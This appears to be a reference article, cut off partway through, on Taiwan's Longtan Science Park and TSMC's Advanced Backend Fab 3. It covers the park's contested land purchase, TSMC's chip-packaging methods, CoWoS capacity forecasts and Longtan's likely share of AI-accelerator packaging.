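# Longtan Science Park and TSMC's Advanced Backend Fab 3

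## The park and how TSMC came to it

Longtan Science Park (龍潭科學園區) is a state-run industrial estate in Longtan District, in the south of Taoyuan, Taiwan. It is one of the six campuses of Hsinchu Science Park. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, has a plant there called Advanced Backend Fab 3 (AP3). It uses AP3 only to package and test chips that it has made elsewhere. In May 2026 the park's managers said they would soon submit a plan for a third phase, including a TSMC wafer plant, for government review, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC seeks approval for advanced fab in expanded Hsinchu Science Park* (2026).

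### How a Taiwanese science park works

In a science park, the state buys the land and rents plots to companies. A planning official told prosecutors investigating the Longtan purchase that the public money comes back slowly under this arrangement, but the land stays with the state (Supreme Prosecutors Office, 2012).

Tenants pay rent and a management fee. The rent covers the land and, on some plots, a share of what the state spent on roads, drains and other public works. The fee is 0.2 percent of the tenant's turnover, according to a formal censure (*糾正案文*) issued in July 2009 by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials. How soon the state recovers its money therefore depends a good deal on how much the tenants sell.

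The Hsinchu Science Park Bureau ("the Bureau"), under the National Science and Technology Council, runs all six campuses. Rents differ by campus, and the Bureau's *新竹科學園區管理局龍潭園區租金表* (2016) lists only Longtan's. The Bureau updates this table every year.

The first campus opened in Hsinchu in 1980. Chiang Ching-kuo, who led the government while officials were planning the park, had favoured a site in Longtan because the military's Chung-Shan research institute was close by. Shu Shien-siu, the minister behind the idea, wanted private companies next to universities and persuaded Chiang to choose Hsinchu. Longtan is about 20 kilometres north-east of that campus, on the way to Taipei.

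Longtan's first two phases cover about 107 of the six campuses' roughly 1,471 hectares. In late 2024, the six campuses together had 584 companies and about 177,000 workers. Their turnover in 2025 was NT$1.7 trillion, up 12.25 percent from 2024, according to council figures in the Taipei Times (2026). These totals include Hsinchu's own large wafer plants, so they are a poor measure of activity at Longtan. A better indication is the Bureau's statement in June 2023 that tenants had leased 99 percent of Longtan's land (Taipei Times, 2023).

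### Front end and back end

Chipmaking has two stages, the front end and the back end. In the front end, a factory builds transistors and their wiring on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, to make many copies of a chip. In the back end, a factory turns the wafer into usable parts by testing the chips, cutting them apart and packaging them. Packaging a chip means mounting it on a base that protects it and connects it to a circuit board.

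TSMC's main business is the front end. For a long time, companies like it left most packaging to specialist firms because the work was cheaper and needed less precision. Advanced packaging has changed that. It connects chips to each other and to a base with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows, and making this wiring takes some of the same steps as making a chip.

When TSMC opened a packaging plant at Zhunan, south of Hsinchu, it said in a press release that keeping this work in the company let it link the front-end steps to packaging and testing, move capacity between packaging methods, and raise the yield, the share of finished parts that work (TSMC, 2023). A press release is likely to be favourable, but customers plainly wanted more packaging than TSMC could supply. "We cannot fulfill 100 percent of customers' needs," its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors the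 following month. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Wei planned to double capacity for CoWoS, the usual packaging method for AI accelerators, and expected the shortage to ease only at the end of 2024. TSMC still planned to spend only a small fraction of that year's US$32 billion to US$36 billion capital budget on packaging.

### An industrial estate that did not sell

The park started as a private venture. Dayu Development, a joint company of the Koos and Chinatrust business groups, bought hillside land in Longtan, and in 1990 the government designated part of it as an industrial zone. Dayu offered plots for sale in November 1998, but sales were poor. The Control Yuan blamed bad transport links and limits on building on slopes, and noted that some companies that had bought land wanted to leave. By the end of 2001 Dayu was in serious financial trouble. In January 2003 it offered the estate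 to the vice-president's office as a site for a telecommunications park, but the offer led to nothing.

Later that year Quanta Display, the LCD-panel arm of the computer maker Quanta, wanted land in northern Taiwan for factories. In August 2003 James Lee, then head of the Bureau, suggested Longtan or the Tongluo campus. Quanta's chairman, Barry Lam, turned down Longtan. He preferred an estate near the Taoyuan coast and asked the Bureau to make it a science park. The Bureau inspected the estate and refused, and by late October Quanta was asking the government for Longtan.

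Two official inquiries disagree about this change of mind. The Control Yuan held that the Bureau had ruled out the coastal estate on largely false grounds to push Longtan. The Supreme Prosecutors Office rejected that finding based on sworn testimony. The head of Quanta's site team said that the coastal estate had room for three factories and Longtan for five, and an official said that the coastal estate could not meet the company's water and power needs. The prosecutors have the better evidence on the choice of site, since it comes from the company that was choosing.

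How the state came to pay for the land is another matter. The cabinet's planning council had left two options open:

- the state would buy the estate and more land beside it, for about NT$10.95 billion, and rent it to Quanta;
- Quanta would buy the developed land itself, and the state would then bring it into the science park.

In early January 2004 President Chen Shui-bian called the premier and other officials to a meeting and, according to prosecutors, decided on the state purchase. The cabinet approved it in principle on 28 January, and the Bureau counts Longtan as part of Hsinchu Science Park from that date. On 9 February the Bureau signed a contract with Dayu. The Control Yuan found that Chen and his wife had taken NT$400 million from the head of Dayu for assisting the sale. In 2012 the prosecutors closed a related inquiry into a former cabinet secretary-general and a former head of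 the science council, and found neither criminally liable.

Whether the state paid too much is less clear. The Control Yuan objected that about 25 of the 68 hectares were roads and other public land, which Dayu should have handed over for free, and put the overpayment at nearly NT$2.4 billion. A Taipei court rejected that reading of the law in December 2011. The prosecutors added that the Bureau had paid about NT$40,650 per ping (3.3 square metres), less than the NT$55,000 to NT$71,509 Dayu was paying to buy back plots from earlier customers. But Dayu had promised the Bureau a complete site, so those customers could hold out for a high price, which weakens the comparison.

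### The display years

Longtan's life as a science park therefore began with a display maker. In February 2004, Chiu's *Quanta Display to build new plants in the Koos Lungtan Industrial Park* reported a plan for sixth- and seventh-generation LCD plants on 76 hectares. (Each generation uses larger sheets of glass than the one before.) Chen broke ground on 2 March and promised the area 10,000 jobs, according to Chen's party, the DPP. In its hurry, Quanta began work without its permits, and the county fined it about NT$14 million.

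The project then shrank. Quanta had proposed five panel factories, then cut the plan to three, plus two plants for assembling panels into modules, and in the end built one of each. AU Optronics (AUO), a rival display maker, took over in October 2006. The site's turnover in 2008 was NT$54.3 billion, about a quarter of the forecast. At that level, a management fee of 0.2 percent of turnover would bring the Bureau about NT$109 million a year, compared with a land deal worth more than NT$8.6 billion. AUO also gave up some of the land it had leased, and in 2009 the Control Yuan complained that land was lying idle.

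The second phase added no factory space. Lee had spoken of about 100 hectares, 60 to 70 of them usable, but most of the ground was too steep. In March 2007 environmental regulators let the Bureau add 30.7 hectares of hillside, on condition that it build no factories there. The Bureau still needed the hillside to raise the park's share of public facilities and green space, which was under 28 percent in the first phase. According to the Control Yuan, science parks were required to have 50 percent.

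In December 2007, a government planning committee reviewed the enlarged site, when AUO's factories were already running. The minutes, the Ministry of the Interior's *內政部區域計畫委員會第220次會議紀錄* (2008), list factory land as 48 percent of the site, which works out to about 51 hectares, and public facilities as 39.8 percent. The committee also wanted more work on the risk of landslides from the slope above the park.

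Changing the land's legal designation took longer than construction. In July 2009, more than five years after the cabinet's approval, the land was still formally an industrial zone. By December 2012, when the prosecutors issued their statement, the government had lifted the industrial designation from the first phase's 76 hectares.

Aspire Park (渴望園區), in the same district, is a separate development led by the computer maker Acer. Construction began in 1999, well before the Bureau came to Longtan. The two parks are easy to confuse because Lin, who translates the name as "Desire Park", places it "in the Science Park of Longtan", and because Acer's plans for its third phase included a semiconductor plant.

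### The Qualcomm factory

Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips, also planned to make displays at Longtan. Pan and Yu reported the plan in August 2010 in *Qualcomm to invest US$2 billion to set up Mirasol display plant*, citing unnamed market sources, though they mistakenly placed Longtan in the Central Taiwan Science Park. The factory was to make Mirasol screens, which save power by reflecting ambient light. Mirasol never found a large market.

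In November 2014 TSMC bought a Qualcomm factory in Longtan for US$85 million, a price that Shen's *TSMC buys Qualcomm Taiwan factory for US$85 million* takes from TSMC's filing with the Taiwan Stock Exchange. In the filing, TSMC gave its aim only as "production purposes", according to Display Daily's *TSMC buys Qualcomm plant*. The factory was probably the Mirasol plant, and it probably became AP3. Both links are inferences from the seller, the district and the timing. TSMC had AP3 at its present Longtan address by the time of its 2018 annual report.

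The price was about 4 percent of the US$2 billion that the market sources had mentioned in 2010, though Qualcomm may never have spent close to that much. If the factory was in the park, TSMC would have bought the building and rented the land from the Bureau.

An old display factory is useful to a packaging business mainly for its clean room, a sealed hall with filtered air and steady temperature and humidity, and for the systems that supply power and pure water and remove fumes. Building these from scratch can take years. A display plant's clean room is unsuitable for the most advanced front-end work, where the smallest features are a few nanometres across. But the wiring in a package is far coarser, usually a micrometre or more, and tolerates more dust, so a packaging company can refit such a building and start sooner than it could on bare land.

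TSMC's later dealings with display makers fit this explanation. In August 2024 it agreed to pay NT$17.14 billion (US$531 million), about six times the Longtan price, for an Innolux plant and equipment in southern Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to buy plant, equipment from Innolux for over NT$17 billion* (2024). Two years later, unnamed sources told a Taiwanese newspaper that TSMC was negotiating for two AUO factories near Taichung to speed up its packaging expansion. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) relayed the story and added that the companies had not signed an agreement. Speed remains a reasonable guess for TSMC's motive at Longtan in 2014.

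### AP3 in TSMC's own list

TSMC's 2022 company directory, *Contact Information*, gives the plant's official name as Advanced Backend Fab 3 and its address as 101 Longyuan 6th Road, Longtan District, Taoyuan City. The company's 2018 annual report gives the same name and address.

The 2022 directory lists five Advanced Backend Fabs, numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. TSMC numbers its wafer plants separately, so the plant it lists simply as "Fab 3", in Hsinchu, is not AP3.

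## What AP3 does: four packaging methods told apart

TSMC's directory lists AP3's name and address but not what the plant produces. Company documents and press reports link Longtan to four packaging methods: InFO, WMCM, CoWoS and CoPoS. TSMC has used AP3 for InFO and CoWoS and is reportedly converting part of it to WMCM. TSMC is still testing CoPoS, in a different building in the same park.

The packaging method usually indicates the type of chip. TSMC uses InFO mainly for phone processors, and WMCM is reportedly its replacement. CoWoS is for AI accelerators, the processors built to train or run AI models. TSMC is developing CoPoS for the largest of these.

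### InFO

InFO stands for Integrated Fan-Out. The contacts on a phone processor are too small and too close together to connect directly to a circuit board. TSMC therefore sets the chip in a hard resin, called moulding compound, and builds thin layers of metal wiring across the chip and the resin around it. These redistribution layers carry signals outwards to larger contacts that are further apart.

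Phone processors use a version with memory on top. In outline, TSMC:

1. grows tall copper posts on a temporary carrier, usually glass;
2. places tested chips face up between the posts;
3. moulds resin around the chips and posts, then grinds it down until the copper shows;
4. builds the redistribution layers over this surface and adds solder balls;
5. removes the carrier, mounts a memory package on the other side and cuts the packages apart.

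The copper posts connect the memory to the wiring below. According to TSMC's product page *整合型扇出 (InFO) 封裝技術*, this version does not need an organic substrate, the small laminated board under most processors. This makes the package thinner than the older design, and TSMC also claims better electrical and thermal performance.

Unlike the other methods, InFO places the chips before the wiring is built. If a wiring layer is faulty, TSMC also loses the good chip under it. That loss is tolerable for one small processor, but much less so for a package with several expensive chips.

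The A10 in Apple's 2016 iPhone 7 was the first phone processor that TSMC packaged with InFO in large volume. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC still described high-volume InFO production for mobile devices. TSMC also offers a version on a substrate for networking chips split into several smaller ones.

TSMC bought its Longtan building less than two years before the iPhone 7 went on sale, so AP3 is a likely site for the first InFO lines. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (September 2023) provides more direct evidence, relaying a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times. The newspaper, which named no source, described Longtan as mainly an InFO plant, with output of about 100,000 units a month and a smaller amount of CoWoS. The "units" are probably wafers, because the newspaper's CoWoS totals, given in the same units, are close to other estimates in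 wafers.

By then TSMC had also moved some InFO capacity to the Southern Taiwan Science Park. The newspaper mentioned the move while discussing where CoWoS could expand, which suggests that TSMC wanted to make room for CoWoS at Longtan. But it did not state that motive or say how much floor space the move freed. Longtan was still short of space afterwards, and Zhunan remained the main site for CoWoS expansion.

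### WMCM

In a wafer-level multi-chip module (WMCM), the memory sits next to the processor instead of on top of it, and both connect to the same redistribution layers. Other chips, such as one for high-speed input and output, can sit beside them.

Press accounts describe this layout but not the exact order of the steps. Whatever the order, TSMC has to connect several tested chips to shared wiring at wafer level, mould resin around them, add solder balls and cut the wafer into finished modules.

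Unnamed sources told the Commercial Times that WMCM allows denser connections, better yield and better heat control than InFO, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands WMCM Packaging for Apple* (2026). The claim about heat is plausible, since a processor with no memory on top can lose heat upwards more easily. WMCM also differs from CoWoS in that its chips share redistribution layers, with no separate silicon interposer under them, and its reported products are consumer devices.

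The first of these is Apple's A20 chip for the iPhone 18. MacRumors' *iPhone 18's Advanced A20 Chip Packaging Gains Momentum at TSMC* (2025) described a dedicated line for it, with mass production due in 2026. The Commercial Times expected MacBook processors and a chip for Apple's headsets to add to demand later.

In January 2026 the newspaper reported that TSMC was getting most of its new WMCM capacity by upgrading InFO equipment at AP3, while building a new line at AP7 in Chiayi. This is the clearest recent account of AP3's work, although it does not come from TSMC. It implies that AP3 still had a good deal of InFO equipment after the earlier move south. Institutional investors estimated that WMCM capacity would reach about 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but that estimate does not separate AP3 from Chiayi.

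### CoWoS

CoWoS stands for Chip on Wafer on Substrate. An AI accelerator must exchange data with its memory very quickly, so designers surround the processor with stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The processor and its HBM need thousands of short connections, far finer than an ordinary substrate can carry. In CoWoS, TSMC puts these connections in an interposer, a thin layer of wiring between the chips and the substrate.

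The work has two parts. In the chip-on-wafer part, TSMC:

1. makes a wafer of interposers, with fine wiring on top and, in the silicon version, vertical connections down into the wafer;
2. bonds tested processors and HBM stacks to it, face down, through tiny solder bumps;
3. fills the gaps with resin and moulds the chips in place;
4. grinds the back of the wafer until the vertical connections show, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into pieces.

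In the on-substrate part, TSMC or another company solders each piece to an organic substrate, fits a lid or stiffening frame, adds solder balls and tests the result. This part uses coarser connections and handles individual pieces rather than whole wafers.

TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls CoWoS a "chip-last" process, meaning the interposer is made before the chips are attached. TSMC can therefore reject a faulty interposer before wasting a processor and several HBM stacks on it. In InFO for phones, by contrast, TSMC builds the wiring over chips already embedded in resin.

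There are three variants, which differ in the interposer:

- CoWoS-S has one piece of silicon. TSMC has produced it since 2012.
- CoWoS-R has redistribution layers of copper and polymer in place of silicon. These are more flexible, which protects the solder joints in a large package. Production began in 2023.
- CoWoS-L has small silicon bridges inside a larger interposer, so that there is silicon only where chips need the finest connections. Production began in 2024.

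Interposer size is usually measured in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, about 830 square millimetres. TSMC recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for interposers larger than 3.3 reticles. In 2019 its largest interposer in this family was about two reticles and held up to six HBM stacks. In October 2026 C.C. Wei told investors that five-reticle packages were in volume production and that nine- and 14-reticle versions were in development, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the earnings call (2026). Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC expects to start making the 14-reticle version, with 20 HBM stacks, in 2028.

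The best evidence for CoWoS work at Longtan is TSMC's 2019 annual report, in which the company wrote that AP3 and AP5 had "joined forces with AP1", the original CoWoS plant, to meet demand. AP3 was therefore involved in CoWoS at least three years before the generative AI boom.

TSMC did not say which part, and a site may do only one of the two. The Commercial Times reported in 2023 that AP5, in Taichung, was expanding its on-substrate work first and would start expanding chip-on-wafer work a year later. If AP3 did only one part, another plant would have to do the other to complete its CoWoS output.

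Later reports disagree on how much CoWoS AP3 handled. Less than two weeks after the account of Longtan as mainly an InFO plant, TrendForce's *TSMC Deploys Manpower to Support Longtan and Tainan Facilities* (2023) reported a rumour that TSMC was sending staff to the "CoWoS-focused Longtan facility". In May 2024, unnamed industry sources said that Longtan's capacity of 20,000 wafers a month was full, according to TrendForce (2024).

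That figure is hard to interpret. If it covers all the plant's work, it is far below the 100,000 units of InFO reported eight months earlier. If it covers only CoWoS, it is more than the 12,000 to 14,000 wafers a month that equipment suppliers had expected from the whole company at the end of 2023. AP3 clearly did some CoWoS work, but neither number is reliable enough to estimate how much.

### CoPoS and the case for rectangles

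Chip on Panel on Substrate (CoPoS) differs from CoWoS mainly because TSMC assembles the chips on a large rectangular panel instead of a round wafer. TSMC has settled on a panel measuring 310 by 310 millimetres, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026). A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across.

The panel has about 36 percent more area than the wafer, but the bigger gain comes from its shape. Square packages leave gaps along the wafer's round edge, and larger packages leave larger gaps. The figures below come from simple geometry and ignore saw cuts and edge margins.

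| Square package | Fit on a 300 mm wafer | Fit on a 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm a side | about 650 (92% of the area) | 961 (100%) |
| 100 mm a side | 4 (57%) | 9 (94%) |

A square package 100 millimetres on a side has an area of about 12 reticles, between the two sizes that Wei said were in development. The panel holds more than twice as many packages of that size as the wafer. The change of shape would matter much less for a phone processor.

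CoPoS is mainly a way to save money, since TSMC plans to make a 14-reticle package with CoWoS anyway. Wei told investors in October that CoPoS was meant to control future costs. In a post quoted in ProPakistani's *TSMC's New Tech Could Improve Performance and Cut AI Chip Costs* (2026), the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo likewise wrote that CoPoS should improve the economics of packages larger than about 9.5 reticles.

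TSMC has not published the process in full, but a reported list of equipment gives its outline. 东方财富网's *台积电CoPoS产业化加速* (2026), relaying Taiwan's DIGITIMES, lists machines for these stages:

1. handling the glass panel;
2. coating it with light-sensitive film and exposing the wiring pattern;
3. plating copper and grinding the surface flat;
4. placing the chips and moulding resin around them;
5. inspecting and sorting the finished pieces.

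The pieces then go onto a substrate, as in CoWoS. Kuo described using glass first as a temporary carrier during assembly and then as the core of the final substrate, between layers of insulating film. The glass core is harder because manufacturers have to drill very small holes through it without cracking the glass and then fill them with metal. TrendForce's analysts do not expect commercial production until after 2030.

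This may explain why forecasts for CoPoS differ. TrendForce and Kuo both expect mass production in the second half of 2028. DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) links its later date to drilling through-glass vias (TGVs). A first version that used glass only as a carrier could arrive earlier.

No product uses CoPoS yet. Nvidia's planned Feynman accelerators may be the first, according to TrendForce.

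### The trial line is not in AP3

TSMC's trial line for CoPoS is in a plant that belongs to VisEra (采鈺), a TSMC subsidiary that works on image sensors. TSMC leased part of VisEra's Longtan plant for the line in 2025, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *台積電在龍潭居民撤回反對後 將取得兩座1.4奈米晶圓廠用地* (2026), which named no source for the lease. Reports that place the line only "at VisEra" could also mean VisEra's Hsinchu plant, but the Commercial Times also refers to a pilot line in Longtan.

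VisEra's Longtan plant is separate from AP3. It is at 89 Longyuan 1st Road and has its own factory registration, according to a greenhouse-gas verification statement by the auditor DNV (2025). AP3 is at 101 Longyuan 6th Road. A report of "CoPoS at Longtan" is therefore not evidence of a new line at AP3.

Accounts of the line's progress in 2026 are not entirely consistent:

- The first tools reportedly arrived in February, with completion expected by June.
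- In early June, Wei told shareholders that a pilot line was already in place and that mass production was two to three years away, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Runs Dual-Track Evaluation on CoPoS Pilot Line* (2026).
- Later that month, supply-chain sources told Chen (2026), in *Global suppliers race accelerates*, that the first demonstration tools were at VisEra.
- In August, Wei was reported as saying that the line was still under construction and needed about another year before its technology and yield were ready for customers, according to TrendForce.

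Wei's two statements are compatible if TSMC had installed some of the equipment by June and was adding more in August. Either way, the line was for testing in late 2026, not for supplying customers. TSMC was reportedly comparing two sets of equipment, one led by large international suppliers and one from Taiwanese companies, on stability, cost, delivery time and local support. Small-volume trial production should follow in 2027.

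### Does packaging phone processors count as AI capacity?

An estimate of how many accelerators TSMC can package should include AP3's CoWoS output but not its InFO and WMCM output for Apple. An extra wafer of phone processors adds nothing to the supply of accelerators for data centres. A company could still describe the plant that packages phone processors as part of the AI supply chain, because they can run AI models among other tasks.

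The packaging method alone does not always show whether a chip is for AI. TSMC has also used InFO to build a wafer-sized system, mainly from logic chips, and it offers InFO for networking chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers. If AP3 made such products, some of its InFO work would support AI. But the reports on Longtan link its InFO lines to phones.

Capacity that TSMC could convert is a separate quantity from current output. How much of AP3 would be useful depends on several things:

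- Floor space. AP3 was already short of it in 2023, so a new CoWoS line would probably have to replace something else.
- Tools. InFO and CoWoS both involve plating, moulding and grinding on 300-millimetre wafers, so TSMC could probably keep some machines. It would still need equipment to bond processors and HBM to interposers and, for on-substrate work, to mount and test very large packages.
- Staff. Engineers who know wafer-level packaging have relevant experience but would need training on the new line. The staff transfers reported in 2023 suggest that TSMC can also bring people from other plants.
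- Parts and approval. CoWoS needs interposers, HBM and substrates, and a shortage of any of them would leave a converted line idle. Customers also have to approve packages from a new line before TSMC can ship them in volume.

Converting AP3 to CoPoS would require more changes. Tools made for round 300-millimetre wafers usually cannot handle square panels, so TSMC would have to replace much of the equipment and would benefit more from AP3's floor space and staff than from its existing machines.

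Such changes are easier at AP6 in Zhunan, which can switch capacity between InFO and CoWoS, according to TSMC (2023). AP3 is older and probably began as a display factory, so it may not be as flexible.

TSMC would also need somewhere else to do the phone work. It had the Southern Taiwan Science Park for some of its InFO lines in 2023, and Chiayi could in principle take more of the WMCM work. But the changes reported at AP3 in January 2026 keep its equipment packaging Apple's processors. As long as Apple needs those lines, TSMC cannot switch them to accelerators without first adding WMCM capacity elsewhere.

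## How much AI accelerators depend on Longtan

Only AP3's CoWoS work adds to the supply of AI accelerators, so the industry's reliance on Longtan depends on how much of that work AP3 does compared with what TSMC's other plants and outside companies can do.

### TSMC's packaging plants

TSMC had 11 packaging facilities at six sites in Taiwan in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. AP3 is the only one in Longtan. Several of the plants use SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), which stacks chips directly on top of each other and joins them copper to copper. The stack can then go into a CoWoS package.

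TSMC has described the work at AP1 and AP6. Most of the detail below about the other sites comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources.

| Site | Plants | Main methods | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | AP1 | CoWoS (the original plant) | Operating |
| Longtan | AP3 | InFO and WMCM, some CoWoS | Operating, with InFO equipment moving to WMCM |
| Zhunan | AP6A, AP6B, AP6C | SoIC, CoWoS, InFO | Operating and expanding |
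| Taichung | AP5 | CoWoS | Operating, with a second building (AP5B) due in 2026 |
| Tainan | AP2A, AP2B, AP2C | InFO, probably some CoWoS | Operating |
| Tainan | AP8 | CoWoS | Increasing output, with a second building planned |
| Chiayi | AP7 | WMCM and SoIC, with CoWoS and CoPoS to follow | First plant in production, second close to it |

AP8, in the display factory that TSMC agreed to buy from Innolux in 2024, has the largest known CoWoS capacity. Tom's Hardware expected AP8's capacity to pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. In January 2026, supply-chain sources told a Taiwanese newspaper that TSMC would add a second CoWoS building there, according to TMTPost (2026).

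Chiayi is harder to describe because the plans keep changing. *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* (Chen and Chen, 2025) listed the first building for Apple's WMCM, the next two for SoIC and a later one for CoPoS. By January 2026, TSMC reportedly planned to convert the SoIC line to CoWoS, but Tom's Hardware still expected one of the Chiayi buildings to produce about 12,000 SoIC wafers a month.

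TrendForce reported in December 2025 that archaeological remains had delayed the first Chiayi building, so TSMC began installing equipment in the second one first. On 12 July 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, the head of the National Science and Technology Council, said that one Chiayi plant was in mass production and another would follow soon.

Wu was speaking at the groundbreaking for Chiayi's second phase, and reports disagree about how many new plants the phase includes. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reported three. AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) reported two and quoted Wu as saying that the phase "will include a third and fourth plant". Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* also reported two. Two is the safer figure for firm plans because it matches Wu's words.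 A third new plant may be a later option, since Wallstreetcn's *量产与动工同月落地* (2026) reported that the site had room for further plants after the fourth. The county government expects to finish the infrastructure on the 90-hectare site by 2031.

In June 2026 Taiwan's Central News Agency reported market rumors of another TSMC packaging plant, at Erlin in central Taiwan, which TSMC had not confirmed (中央社's *台積電先進封裝廠5地開花 傳評估中科二林設廠未獲證實* (2026)). None of this recent growth is at Longtan. TSMC named Chiayi and Tainan as the places where it expanded advanced packaging in 2025.

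### Capacity and demand

In public TSMC mostly gives growth rates for CoWoS, so the figures in wafers per month come from analysts and the press. These are forecasts of its capacity at the end of 2026, or for 2026 as a whole:

- December 2024: 90,000, from the Commercial Times, in TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024).
- 2025: about 100,000, from Chen and Chen.
- March 2026: 125,000, from Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, who described it as TSMC's own raised target.
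- June 2026: 120,000 to 140,000, from institutional investors cited in the Economic Daily News and relayed by TrendForce.
- July 2026: 140,000, raised from 120,000, from the brokerage Mizuho, in TechNews's *對手看不到車尾燈！* (2026).
- August 2026: 120,000, from 黃 (2026), in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, an opinion piece.
- September 2026: 130,000, from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese report.

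The forecasts rose by almost half in under two years and then settled between 120,000 and 140,000. Their agreement is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because analysts and reporters in this field often rely on the same suppliers for information. Forecasts for later years are less firm. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relayed market talk, and AsiaAI.FYI gave 260,000 for 2028.

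At its Taiwan symposium in May 2026, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027 and that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, according to TrendForce. Growth of 80 percent a year for four years is a 10.5-fold increase, which roughly matches the forecast rise in wafer demand.

On 1 September 2026 Jun He, the TSMC vice president responsible for advanced packaging, said that demand was growing by 80 percent a year and should stay strong until 2029 (Liberty Times's *台積電進駐高雄白埔園區* (2026)). At that rate, demand would more than triple between 2026 and 2028, while CoWoS capacity would only double under the forecasts above. The comparison is rough because his figure covers all advanced packaging, but it suggests that TSMC will need outside help or new methods such as CoPoS.

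CoWoS supply was short throughout the second half of 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei called capacity "extremely tight" on 16 July. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still described a shortage in September. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, unconfirmed by TSMC, that the company might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%.

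Demand looked less certain in 2025, when Chen and Chen discussed reports that TSMC was using only 60 percent of its CoWoS capacity. They suggested that TSMC had expanded too fast or that Nvidia and others had adjusted their orders. Wallstreetcn later described the lines as full from 2024 to 2026. The two accounts cannot both be right for the whole period, and the shortage since then suggests that the 60 percent figure was either wrong or true only briefly.

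### Longtan's share

There is no sound public estimate of Longtan's share of CoWoS, but a rough range is possible. The closest is the May 2024 figure of 20,000 wafers a month, which came from unnamed sources and may include other packaging methods.

The top of the range assumes that all 20,000 wafers were CoWoS and that AP3 has kept that capacity. Longtan would then have 14 to 17 percent of TSMC's total of 120,000 to 140,000. The evidence suggests that AP3's CoWoS capacity has not grown since 2024, although it could have. The plant was short of space, TSMC was expanding elsewhere, and AP3's InFO equipment was reportedly going to WMCM.

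The bottom of the range is zero, because TSMC could have stopped CoWoS work at AP3. TSMC wrote in its 2019 annual report that AP3 was helping to supply CoWoS, but it could have moved that work since. Chen and Chen give one reason to take this possibility seriously. They write that early in the AI boom, TSMC repurposed an InFO line at Longtan to make CoWoS in Tainan, because the two methods could share some equipment. If so, some of Longtan's contribution to AI was equipment that TSMC moved to Tainan.

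Floor space also suggests a modest share. When AP6 opened at Zhunan in June 2023, TSMC said that its clean room was larger than those of all its other packaging plants combined. AP3 therefore had less than half of the total clean-room space, or less than an eighth if the four older plants were of equal size. TSMC has since added AP7 and AP8, which further reduces AP3's share.

This evidence is consistent with a share between zero and 17 percent, more likely below 10 percent than above it. However, if AP3 does only one of the two parts of CoWoS, a stoppage there could also hold up work at other plants and so delay more accelerators than AP3's own capacity suggests.

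Longtan's share of WMCM is probably much higher, because most of the early growth was to come from AP3's converted equipment. TrendForce reported that institutional investors expected TSMC's total WMCM capacity to pass 120,000 wafers a month in 2027.

### From wafers to accelerators

A wafer of CoWoS capacity can mean very different numbers of accelerators, depending on the size of the package. A common approximation for the number of packages on a round wafer is:

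packages per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one interposer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the interposer's. The second subtracts the interposers that the wafer's round edge cuts off.

A full reticle exposure field is 858 square millimetres, so an interposer of 3.3 reticles has an area S of about 2,831 square millimetres. For a 300 mm wafer, the first term is then 25.0 and the second 12.5, which leaves about 12 packages per wafer. A line that processed 1,000 wafers a month with a yield of 95 percent would make 12 packages × 1,000 wafers × 12 months × 0.95, or about 137,000 packages a year. This example illustrates the unit and is not an estimate of AP3's output.

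The inputs are reasonable but not exact. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives 3.3 reticles as about 2,700 square millimetres, which raises the count to 13. The assumed yield is probably too low, since Chen (2026) reported a higher yield in May in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. At a 98 percent yield, the same line would make about 141,000 packages.

The formula is a larger source of error. It works well for small chips but subtracts too much at the wafer's edge for large ones. Squares of 2,831 square millimetres are about 53 mm a side, and 16 of them fit on the wafer in an ordinary grid, before allowing for saw cuts. That would give about 182,000 packages a year at 95 percent. But 黃 wrote that CoWoS currently uses only about 45 percent of the wafer's area, which would be about 11 packages of this size. A plausible count is therefore 11 to 16 per wafer, and the formula's 12 is near the low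 end.

The number of packages per wafer falls quickly as packages get larger. The same kind of grid holds nine packages at 5.5 reticles, the size that 黃 treats as current. TSMC could therefore add much more wafer capacity and still supply few extra packages, although each larger package would contain more processors and memory.

### Is Longtan a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a place whose loss would hold up the whole supply. The case for calling Longtan one rests on four claims:

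1. AI accelerators need CoWoS or a close substitute.
2. Most of that packaging happens in Taiwan.
3. Longtan does a large part of it.
4. Other sites could not replace Longtan's part quickly.

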